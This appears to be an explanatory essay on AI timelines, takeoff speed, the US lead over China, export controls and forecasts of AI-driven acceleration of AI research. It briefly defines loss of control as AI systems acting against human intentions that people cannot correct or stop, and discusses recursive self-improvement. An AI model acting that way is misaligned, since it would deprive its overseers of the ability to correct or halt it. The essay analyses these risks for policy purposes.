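# Short and long AI timelines and the case for racing, keeping a lead or slowing down

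## Timelines, leads and the choice between racing and slowing down

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence able to do most of the work of skilled people, including AI research, with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Companies in the United States and China are trying to build it, and many of the people involved believe it could be dangerous. A country or company that is months ahead of its nearest rival therefore has to decide how to use that lead. It can keep going at full speed to build transformative AI first, or slow down to do safety work and accept a smaller lead. It can also try to hold the rival back.

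The decision is hard because both racing and slowing down carry risks. Developers in a hurry have less time to prevent loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. A country that slows down may let someone else gain a decisive strategic advantage, which is an advantage large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. President Trump has opposed slowing down, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", as Kumari reports in *AI slow down* (2026). Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wants American developers to go more slowly while keeping their lead over China, currently about half a year. Which of them has the better case depends partly on how soon transformative AI will arrive.

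### Transformative AI, timelines and takeoff

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compared four definitions and found all of them somewhat ambiguous, since none specifies how much change in wealth, welfare or power would count as radical. Forecasters usually avoid this ambiguity by choosing a narrower milestone. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), for example, gives separate dates for an "Automated Coder", which fully automates coding, and for superintelligence, which is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Many apparent disagreements about dates arise partly because forecasters are predicting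 different milestones. A forecast that coding will be automated in 2030, for instance, does not imply that transformative AI will arrive that year.

A timeline is the expected time until transformative AI arrives. Strictly, it is a probability distribution over dates, although people tend to quote only the middle of it. The task horizon is a separate measure, from the evaluation organisation METR, of what models can do today: the length of task that a model completes half the time.

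Takeoff is the period from AI that automates the coding in AI research to AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes the feedback loop behind this idea. If an AI tool does 1% of the work of building the next AI, the next one arrives slightly sooner. If later tools do 5%, then 50%, then all of the work, each generation shortens the wait for the next.

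A short timeline does not by itself imply a fast takeoff. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) explicitly separates the two. Its model treats software engineering and research judgement as a single skill, so it can estimate when automation arrives but not how quickly AI progresses afterwards. To estimate that speed, the AI Futures Project's model adds a second phase in which superhuman research judgement speeds up the work further.

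A later arrival still probably means a slower takeoff, for two reasons. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, observes that AI could accelerate its own progress through better software, better chip designs or more chip factories, and that the faster of these loops are likely to become automatic earlier. Also, if each improvement is hard to make, that both delays arrival and slows the progress that follows.

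The length of takeoff matters a great deal to a country with a lead. A country six months ahead could complete a four-month takeoff before its rival had begun. If takeoff lasted four years, the rival would enter it six months later and the two countries would go through most of it together.

### Leads and what they measure

A lead is the number of months since the leader first reached the capability that the follower has today. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* measures the American lead this way, as the time since American models first scored what the best Chinese models score now. Catch-up time, by contrast, is the number of months the follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped.

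The two differ because of diffusion, meaning the part of the follower's progress that comes from the leader's work. Diffusion includes published research, copied methods, theft and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares the follower to a cyclist who rides in another's slipstream and keeps pace with much less effort.

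For example, a follower that is six months behind and owes half its speed to the leader would need twelve months to catch up if the leader stopped and that help ended at once. In practice it would catch up somewhat faster, because it could keep learning from models the leader had already released. A six-month lead therefore limits the leader to a six-month pause only if the follower gains no speed from diffusion.

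The choice also depends on whether the lead belongs to a company or a country. Amodei says the leading American developers are usually at most a few months apart and no more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) calls the race between OpenAI and Anthropic, both American, the most pivotal in the industry. A company that slows down alone is likely to lose its place to a domestic competitor long before a Chinese one catches up. A government that slows all its companies together can use the national lead. In Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), one plan has the US government securing one to three years for safety work, while another relies on a leading company using its own lead of two to nine months.

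Finally, a capability can arrive well before its effects on the economy. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* criticises Anthropic for assuming that transformative capabilities would spread almost at once, including into the military. If adoption takes years, a country could be first to build the technology and second to benefit from it. China's strategy would fit such a world. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chinese developers concentrate on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in the physical world, partly because they lack the computing power and capital of their American competitors. (Economists often call the spread of a technology through an economy "diffusion" too. Adoption is the safer word for it here.)

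### Three policies that people call racing

Racing in the strict sense means developing AI as fast as possible to get there before a rival. Senator Ted Cruz, quoted in a Lawfare critique of the idea that the race must be won at all costs, wants to "outrace" China in innovation and spare developers European-style regulation. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, drew a similar conclusion from the size of the lead, which he put at six to nine months, and said that "every month counts".

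Keeping the lead means staying the same distance ahead of the rival, however fast one moves. The usual methods are export controls, protection against theft and measures against distillation. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* describes the task as largely not squandering an existing advantage. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and has a commercial interest in this policy, which is a reason to check its claims about the lead but not to dismiss them.

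Spending the lead means slowing down by up to the length of the lead and using the time for safety work. It is a form of pacing, which means deliberately advancing capabilities more slowly than one could. Pacing does not have to mean stopping. Amodei advocates pacing but has called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", as Zvi notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Not every delay counts as pacing. ChinaTalk points out that a company that holds back finished models for longer testing while building new ones has slowed its releases but not the growth of its capabilities.

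American chip policy shows that a government can hold a rival back without speeding up its own AI development. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and barred US persons from supporting advanced Chinese chip facilities. It widened the controls in 2023 and 2024 (International Center for Law & Economics, *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*). None of these measures required American labs to train models sooner. The Dutch government can likewise limit what the equipment maker ASML sells to China, whether or not any Dutch company trains frontier models, although the cost is considerable, since 29% of ASML's sales in 2023 went to customers in China.

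Amodei has proposed combining controls abroad with a limit on the pace of AI development at home, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* also recommends extending the lead, partly "to buy more time to manage risks". If controls stretched a lead from six months to twelve, the leader could spend six months on safety and still be as far ahead as before. Racing rules out such a slowdown because it uses every available month for capabilities. A leader who is already comfortably ahead may also gain little from racing, since arriving first by a year is not obviously better than arriving first by three months.

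The word "race" also suggests a finish line. Hyperdimensional's *The Bitter Lessons*, by a contributor to the White House plan "Winning the Race", argues that there is none and that the two countries understand the goal differently. This objection is strongest if AI changes the balance of power gradually. If the first country to go through takeoff would gain a decisive strategic advantage, there is something like a finish line.

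### Why the arrival date matters

The same lead can justify different policies at different dates, because at least four things depend on when transformative AI arrives.

The most obvious question is whether today's lead will still exist. Forethought's note compares three dates for the full automation of AI research and gives separate guesses from its two authors, Will and Mia.

| Guess | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
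|---|---|---|---|
| The US, rather than China, wins the race (Will) | 95% | 80% | 50% |
| Some country gains a decisive strategic advantage (Will) | 90% | 75% | 60% |
| The US gains a decisive strategic advantage (Mia) | 85% | 55% | 35% |
| China gains a decisive strategic advantage (Mia) | 10% | 30% | 50% |

If we assume for simplicity that Will's two rows are independent, multiplying them gives the United States a chance of decisive advantage of about 86%, 60% and 30%, which is close to Mia's figures. They disagree more about China, for which the same calculation gives 5%, 15% and 30%. On Will's figures, a later arrival makes it less likely that anyone dominates, whereas on Mia's, most of the chance the United States loses goes to China. These are two people's guesses, and according to the note they appear in, a slightly different model could have changed its overall ranking of the scenarios.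 The general claim that a later arrival makes a lead worth less seems better founded than any of the numbers.

A later arrival of advanced AI would also give people time to finish more safety work beforehand. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, the source of much of the field's money and staff, has historically grown by 10–25% a year. At those rates, resources would grow by a factor of about 1.5 to 2.4 in four years and 2.6 to 9.3 in ten. Researchers would have longer to train successors and build on earlier results, and a slower takeoff could give them more time to use AI systems of roughly human ability, under human control, for safety research. However, AI that arrives early is more likely to come from models like today's, which learn from human text and may therefore be unusually easy to align with human values.

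A slowdown of a given length also matters more when timelines are short. A six-month slowdown adds 25% to a two-year timeline and 5% to a ten-year one.

Timelines also affect which policies can take effect in time. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that new factories come too late if timelines are short. The chipmaker TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020 and took about five years to produce chips there. Commenters replied that the post had treated a spectrum as a choice between two extremes, and its author largely agreed. One commenter estimated that controls adopted in 2025 could begin to affect Chinese AI models in 2027 if they covered chips, and around 2030 if they covered chipmaking equipment. Assuming the same lags, chip controls adopted in December 2026 could begin to affect those models in late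 2028, and equipment controls around the end of 2031.

If transformative AI is only a few years away, China can buy, smuggle or rent chips, learn from American models and use its own hardware more efficiently, but it has little time to rebuild an entire supply chain. With a decade or more it can try, and according to Brookings it already seeks to localise nearly every major segment. The International Center for Law & Economics therefore calls the timeline debate fundamental to export controls. If transformative AI comes within two or three years, the controls could limit China's use of it at scale. If it takes ten, they may have hastened Chinese self-sufficiency and cost American firms revenue. A later date also gives China more time to respond by negotiating treaties.

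### What two to six years means

Counted from December 2026, a short timeline of two to six years means arrival between late 2028 and late 2032, and a long timeline of ten years or more means late 2036 or after. Forethought's earliest case, the end of 2027, is sooner than either, so its figures for that year probably overstate how secure the American position would be on a short timeline.

The years from late 2032 to late 2036 have features of both cases. Controls on chipmaking equipment adopted now would have had time to work, and factories begun now would be running. China may have caught up in chips. A commenter on the forum post who works on chip export policy thought significant catch-up was likely after 2035 and much less likely before. In Forethought's 2035 scenario, the United States probably still gets there first, but China has a substantial chance of doing so. Takeoff is probably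 slower than it would have been in 2027, and governments have had most of a decade to get used to working with AI. An argument that relies on America's current advantage in chips is therefore fairly safe for an arrival in 2033 but much less so for one in 2036.

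## How soon forecasters expect transformative AI and why they disagree

Published dates for AI that could do most skilled work run from 2027 to the next century. The AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, is at the early end. On 10 November 2026, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. The second kind of AI would more than meet the definition of transformative AI, so these forecasters think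 transformative AI may well arrive before the two-to-six-year range begins.

The developers' own dates are also early. In 2025 Anthropic predicted that "powerful AI", which Amodei describes as smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, would exist by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* argues that this was unlikely. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of an AI building its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028 at roughly 60%, The Decoder reported in May 2026. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called this an internal goal that the company might completely fail to meet, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026).

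Larger groups of forecasters give later dates. On Metaculus, a site where anyone can submit forecasts, the July 2026 medians were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of its expert panel in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the largest survey of AI researchers, in which AI Impacts questioned 2,778 of them in late 2023.

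| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Median | By end of 2028 | By end of 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Nov 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | over 50% | over 50% |
| Lifland and colleagues | Nov 2026 | Better than top experts at virtually all tasks | varies by forecaster | at least 35–65% | at least 35–65% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | "Powerful AI" | early 2027 (a prediction, not a median) | no figure | no figure |
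| Clark (Anthropic) | May 2026 | AI builds its successor unaided | by 2028 | about 60% | at least 60% |
| OpenAI | Oct 2025 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 (a target) | no figure | no figure |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | Aug 2028 | just over 50% | over 50% |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | Oct 2032 | under 50% | just over 50% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Apr–May 2026 | Better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical job | 2050, if before 2100 | under 40% | under 40% |
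| AI Impacts' researchers | late 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 | over 10% | under 50% |
| AI Impacts' researchers | late 2023 | Machines can do every occupation | 2116 | under 10% | under 10% |

The entries with "over", "under" or "at least" follow from a published median or percentile. For example, an 80% chance of AGI this century, with half of that probability before 2050, means about a 40% chance by 2050.

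The forecasts with longer timelines are also older. The AI Impacts survey predates most of the progress in AI agents, and the Metaculus and Forecasting Research Institute figures predate the November 2026 evidence that led the AI Futures Project to revise its forecast. Some of the gap may close when those forecasters update.

### Why a median is not enough

Two people can give the same median date and disagree almost completely about the next six years. The two invented forecasts below both have a median of late 2034.

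| Arrival | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|
| Before late 2028 | 0% | 5% |
| Late 2028 to late 2032 | 10% | 40% |
| Late 2032 to late 2034 | 40% | 5% |
| Late 2034 to late 2036 | 40% | 5% |
| After late 2036 | 10% | 45% |

Forecaster A believes that transformative AI needs a roughly known quantity of chips and power, which will take about eight years to build. Forecaster B believes that today's methods will either succeed within a few years or hit a problem that takes decades to solve. They give the same central estimate, but B thinks transformative AI is rather unlikely to arrive around that date. B gives four times as much probability as A to a short timeline and four and a half times as much to a long one.

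Real forecasts tend to have a long tail somewhat like B's. In discussing its December 2025 model, the AI Futures Project explained that computing power and the number of human researchers will grow more slowly in later years. If transformative AI doesn't arrive early, the remaining probability is therefore spread over a long period. Such a model can have a median of 2032 and still give a considerable chance of arrival both by 2029 and after 2040.

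### Different events under one name

The two AI Impacts medians in the table come from a single survey, which asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people (2047) and when they could do every occupation (2116). An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation too. The 69-year gap between the answers makes it hard to take either date literally.

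The other milestones differ in substance. Metaculus's "first general AI system" has to pass tests of knowledge and conversation and also use a robot to assemble a complicated model car. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts forecast when an AI would beat a strong professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Transformative AI only has to do most skilled work and doesn't need a robot, so it could arrive well before either milestone. "Weakly general AI" is an easier threshold and could come first. A Superhuman AI Researcher would presumably also come before transformative AI, though perhaps not long before if takeoff is fast.

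The label AGI hides these differences. Henry Papadatos, director of the French non-profit SaferAI, told The Guardian that the term made sense when AI systems only played games such as chess and Go, HotNews.ro reports. He thinks the term has lost its old meaning now that systems are fairly general.

### Whether task horizons can be extrapolated

Until this summer, the AI Futures Project built its forecasts mainly on METR's task horizons. METR measures these on a set of software problems, after timing human experts on each. One problem, a system for matching payments across currencies and time zones, took experts an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes, according to Marcus in *The latest AI scaling graph*.

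METR first estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. After METR revised its tasks in January 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put the recent trend at tenfold a year. Kokotajlo (2026) adopted a doubling time of four months, and his colleague Eli Lifland adopted four and a half.

The forecast date depends heavily on the doubling time. METR measured a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Reaching 2,000 hours, or one working year, would take a little over seven more doublings. Models would get there in the summer of 2028 if each doubling took four months, or in mid-2030 if each took seven.

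Forecasters also disagree about how long a horizon a coding AI would need before a company would rather lose all its human programmers than the AI. Kokotajlo originally put it at three years, then cut it to one after seeing Opus 4.6. Lifland's figure in the December 2025 model was 125 years, according to a reader's comment that the AI Futures Project confirmed. Going from three years to 125 takes 5.4 doublings, or about two and a half years at the rate they then assumed. That is close to the gap between their medians at the time, which were late 2029 and early 2032.

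They also have to decide whether the doublings will speed up. The AI Futures Project argues that an AI able to outperform people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which a steady exponential never reaches, so the trend would have to grow faster than exponentially at some point. A physicist commenting on the model replied that no human works on anything for more than about 40 years, so a very long but finite horizon would already be superhuman. He noted that chess programs have kept improving at much the same rate since they passed the best human players long ago. He seems right that superhuman AI doesn't require an infinite horizon, but the trend could still speed up for other reasons, such as AI accelerating its own development.

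Growth may also slow. *METR Time Horizons* attributes some of the recent pace to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Developers could increase the computing power used for this training very quickly while it was a small share of their total, but once it is a large share, it can grow only as fast as the total. The post therefore predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, although it still called a median of three years to AGI plausible.

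Horizons cannot currently show whether this has happened, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in their reliance on horizons in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, including doubt over whether any finite horizon corresponds to automated coding. They now prefer to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. In their method, the part of the uplift above 1 doubles at regular intervals, so an uplift of 1.5 becomes 2, then 3, then 5, until it reaches the level they associate with full automation.

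### Whether AI's help with AI research compounds

The feedback loop behind takeoff faces two obstacles: improvements get harder to find, and researchers who work faster still have to wait for experiments to run. Suppose AI's research ability takes twelve months to double. If the next doubling takes nine months and the one after that seven, progress is compounding and takeoff could be short. If they take fourteen months and then seventeen, AI is helping research but not causing explosive growth.

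The best evidence on this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen people and examined unpublished data, including scores for unreleased models. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

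METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR said the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, the estimated speedup was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the processing power used to train models) was not the cause, and guessed that about 80% of the present acceleration came from AI.

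The figure could be too high because the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and because growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster by comparison. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports both caveats, along with METR's warning that progress could instead be faster than estimated if AI takes over more research tasks. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times. Bot Mutiny reports that METR got only 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. That might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

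The choice between 1.9 and 1.4 matters for the forecasts. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, 1.9 implies that AI alone multiplies the pace of progress by about 1.7, as the AI Futures Project reads it, while 1.4 implies about 1.3. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that develops its own successors.) If the lower figure is right, METR's findings roughly match what Greenblatt expected.

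Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. In informal polls, users of its most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into their answers. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic staff for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Even if the answers were accurate, overall progress would not speed up by the same factor, since a programmer who works 12 times as fast may spend most of the day waiting for chips. For the same reason, Lifland and colleagues consider a 1.7-fold acceleration of overall progress much more significant than a 1.7-fold gain in staff productivity.

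Anthropic also measures how much of its research Claude "leads" under human supervision. Using its own models as raters, it put the share at under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. Zvi reports that Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, extended this trend and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. Six months of data is weak support for that projection. Claude presumably took over the easier tasks first, so the last quarter or tenth of the work could take much longer than the trend suggests.

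Ramez Naam is more sceptical in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026). He pointed out in September that OpenAI's models had been making little progress on the company's tests of real research tasks, even as other scores rose. METR's report weakens his case because it shows an acceleration that outsiders could not see in released models. It does not fully refute his case, because METR measured well-specified tasks and found that AI still contributed mainly as an assistant.

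The AI Futures Project had not expected a speed-up this large so soon. Even Kokotajlo's version of its model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance to an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7 times or more by November 2026. Lifland and colleagues then tried several ways of working out what the new figure implied:

- Extending the recent pace of progress in a straight line, with no further speed-up from automation, gives a Superhuman AI Researcher in July or September 2027.
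- Extending Anthropic's automation levels gives late 2027.
- Extending staff reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028.
- Keeping only the runs of the existing model that reach 1.7 by November 2026 gives a median of February 2027.

The last method selects the runs in which AI speeds up research most strongly, so its date will be too early if 1.7 is too high. The date is later if the runs must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May. The first method is more informative because it reaches 2027 without any compounding. But most of these estimates rely on one company's data and on overlapping assumptions, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. The forecasters also warned that they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors.

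AI is probably now speeding up research at Anthropic by a meaningful amount. It is less certain that the speed-up is near a factor of two, and even less certain that it will keep growing. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but it changed its view of them several times during the assessment and is not confident in the conclusion.

### Compute, power and money

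Developers have so far made much of their progress by using more compute, but their spending cannot keep multiplying, because each increase needs more chips, electricity and investors. This is one reason why the AI Futures Project's model has such a long tail. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (Isshiki, 2026), a Japanese trade-press article, attributes the later dates in the model's December 2025 version to shortages of power, data centres and chips. The AI Futures Project, however, said the main reason was that it had lowered its estimate of how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated. METR later found that speed-up to be surprisingly high.

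Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written a series of essays on AI and compute, expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He argues that much of the recent improvement came from two sources. Developers raised reinforcement learning from a small share of training to a large one, which they can do only once. They also let models think for longer before answering, which is hard to continue because it raises the cost of every answer. If he is right, the growth of the last two years came partly from resources that developers have now used up.

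Revenue is the main evidence on how long investors will keep paying. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. Much of this increase came from Anthropic, which was growing faster than OpenAI and made up a rising share of the total. These figures give no sign that money will run short in 2027, but it could by 2030, since three more years of eightfold growth would make revenue 512 times as large. Forecasters who expect limits on compute to slow progress should therefore shift probability from the early 2030s to much later dates and change little about the next two years.

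### From tests to reliable work

A model with a horizon of ten hours fails half of the ten-hour tasks in METR's collection. Employers would usually want a higher success rate, and most jobs consist of tasks where the instructions are vaguer and success is harder to judge than in a programming problem. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* made this point in May 2025, when people were citing METR's first graph as proof of AGI within five years. Marcus, one of the best-known critics of language models, doubted that the time a person needs for a task is a sensible measure of its difficulty. He also complained that enthusiasts had generalized a result about software to messy intellectual work.

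Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They treat inventing AI methods, building useful products and adopting those products as separate steps. The last two depend on real-world experience, law and the willingness of institutions to reorganise. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. On this view, a model could match experts on every test in 2028 and still leave most of the economy unchanged in 2035.

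Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, doubts that current methods will keep succeeding even on the tests. He calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence because, in his view, they learn from text without acquiring a working model of the physical world that they could use to plan.

Together, these arguments make a respectable case for a long timeline. Current methods may keep improving at tasks that developers can check automatically, such as code and mathematics, while the one-off gains from reinforcement learning run out. AI would improve more slowly at research judgement, physical work and long projects with unclear goals, and adoption would add further years. Someone who believes this can accept all of METR's measurements of Anthropic, because they cover exactly the kind of task on which that person would expect progress.

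The slow view has an important gap because barriers to adoption are weakest in AI research, the work that matters most for takeoff. This research takes place inside a few companies that write the software, own the chips and are keen to use every new model at once. If AI research depends mostly on tasks whose results can be checked, the slow view could be right about hospitals and law firms but wrong about when transformative AI will arrive. If it depends on judgement that models acquire slowly, the slow view is much stronger.

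Several earlier arguments for slow progress have not lasted:

- LeCun argued in 2023 that errors would accumulate. If a model makes a fatal mistake at each step with probability *e*, it completes *n* steps with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, so an error rate of 1% leaves less than a 1% chance of finishing 500 steps. The formula assumes that a model cannot notice and repair its mistakes. Models that complete ten-hour programming tasks evidently can.
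- In May 2025 Marcus ridiculed the prediction that within twelve months AI would do a reasonable job on most of the messiest cognitive tasks longer than an hour. For software he was wrong, while for messy work in general the prediction remains unproven.
- Second Thoughts also read METR's first graph as evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. That depended on the seven-month doubling time, which METR has since revised.
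- In January 2026 Malcolm Murray, one of the writers of the International AI Safety Report, told The Guardian that many people had lengthened their timelines over the previous year because AI performance was so uneven, as HotNews.ro relates. The AI Futures Project had just done so. It has since moved in the other direction three times.

### Track records

The most closely watched forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025, in which AI automates coding and then AI research during 2027. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that these dates matched Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication, the scenario was faster than either of them expected, with Kokotajlo's median at 2028 and Lifland's in the early 2030s.

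An outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027*, found that nearly everything the scenario predicted for August 2025 had happened by the end of September, though these were easy predictions made only a few months ahead. When the forecasters later graded their 2025 predictions, they found that events had moved at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. Second Thoughts objected that this score mainly reflected benchmarks and data-centre construction, and that by the forecasters' own estimate AI was giving researchers only 17% of the predicted uplift. One of the scenario's writers replied that the companies' revenue, which is harder to dismiss than a benchmark, had since overtaken the prediction.

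Then in November Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's figures that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. Some of this swing from far behind to slightly ahead is probably measurement error, because the two assessments used different measures of a quantity that nobody can observe directly. An abrupt change in the real world could explain the rest.

The group's medians have also moved a lot. In the first three months of 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They deserve credit for publishing these changes and for revising in both directions. But forecasts that shift by more than a year in a quarter could easily shift back, and a policy that makes sense only if the latest forecast is right would be fragile.

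Forecasting panels have mostly underestimated AI progress. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster (a person with an excellent record on shorter-range questions) expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median AI expert expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The institute has since said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress. Progress also surprised AI researchers, whose median date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys.

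Forecasters have underestimated AI's scores on mathematics tests, which is a good reason to treat 2050 as too late a median but gives little idea of how much too late. A forecaster who underestimated those scores could still be right about how long it takes to get from them to transformative AI. No forecaster has a track record on that question, because transformative AI hasn't arrived yet.

### Forecasters with something to sell

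Anthropic and OpenAI profit if investors and customers believe that transformative AI is close. Anthropic is also preparing to sell shares to the public, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Their predictions therefore deserve less weight, although their staff have access to unreleased models that other forecasters don't.

AI companies sometimes have an incentive to understate their progress, for example when they have promised to take precautions once their models reach a certain level of capability. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of the same document was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR's *Review of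 the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR's independence only partly solves the problem. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep other developers from learning how to go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder to check and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis. The AI Futures Project sells no AI, but it campaigns for an international agreement to slow development, and an early date makes that campaign more urgent. Its November forecast, the earliest in the table, relies more on METR's report than on any other source, so outsiders cannot check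 much of the evidence behind it.

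## How long the American lead over China is and how long it would last

Most measurements made in 2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. The research organisation Epoch AI found an average lag of seven months, ranging from four to 14. NDTV reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, put the lag of leading Chinese models at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

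Others think the lead has gone or is about to grow. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index said the gap had "effectively closed", according to Business Today, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) made a similar claim in July. By November opinion had shifted, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gave reasons why the gap could reach nine months if Chinese developers lose access to rented chips and to the outputs of American models. The remaining estimates differ mainly because they compare different things.

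### Why the measurements differ

Stanford bases its claim on models' scores. American and Chinese models had traded the lead several times since early 2025, and in March 2026 Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7%. Bloomberg Intelligence put China within 6% of the United States in June, compared with an average gap of 10–15% over the previous year, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. We can convert a percentage into months only if we know how fast scores are rising. If they rise by 1% a month, a 6% gap is a six-month lead. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* gives both a percentage and a time gap for one comparison. In June Anthropic's Fable 5 was about 17% ahead of GLM 5.2, from the Beijing developer Zhipu, and a Western model comparable to GLM 5.2 had come out about four months earlier.

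The measured lead depends just as much on the choice of tests. On 16 July the Chinese start-up Moonshot announced Kimi K3. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) estimated its lag by finding the American models that scored just below and just above it and counting the months since their release. K3 was about 1.5 months behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and 5.3 months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

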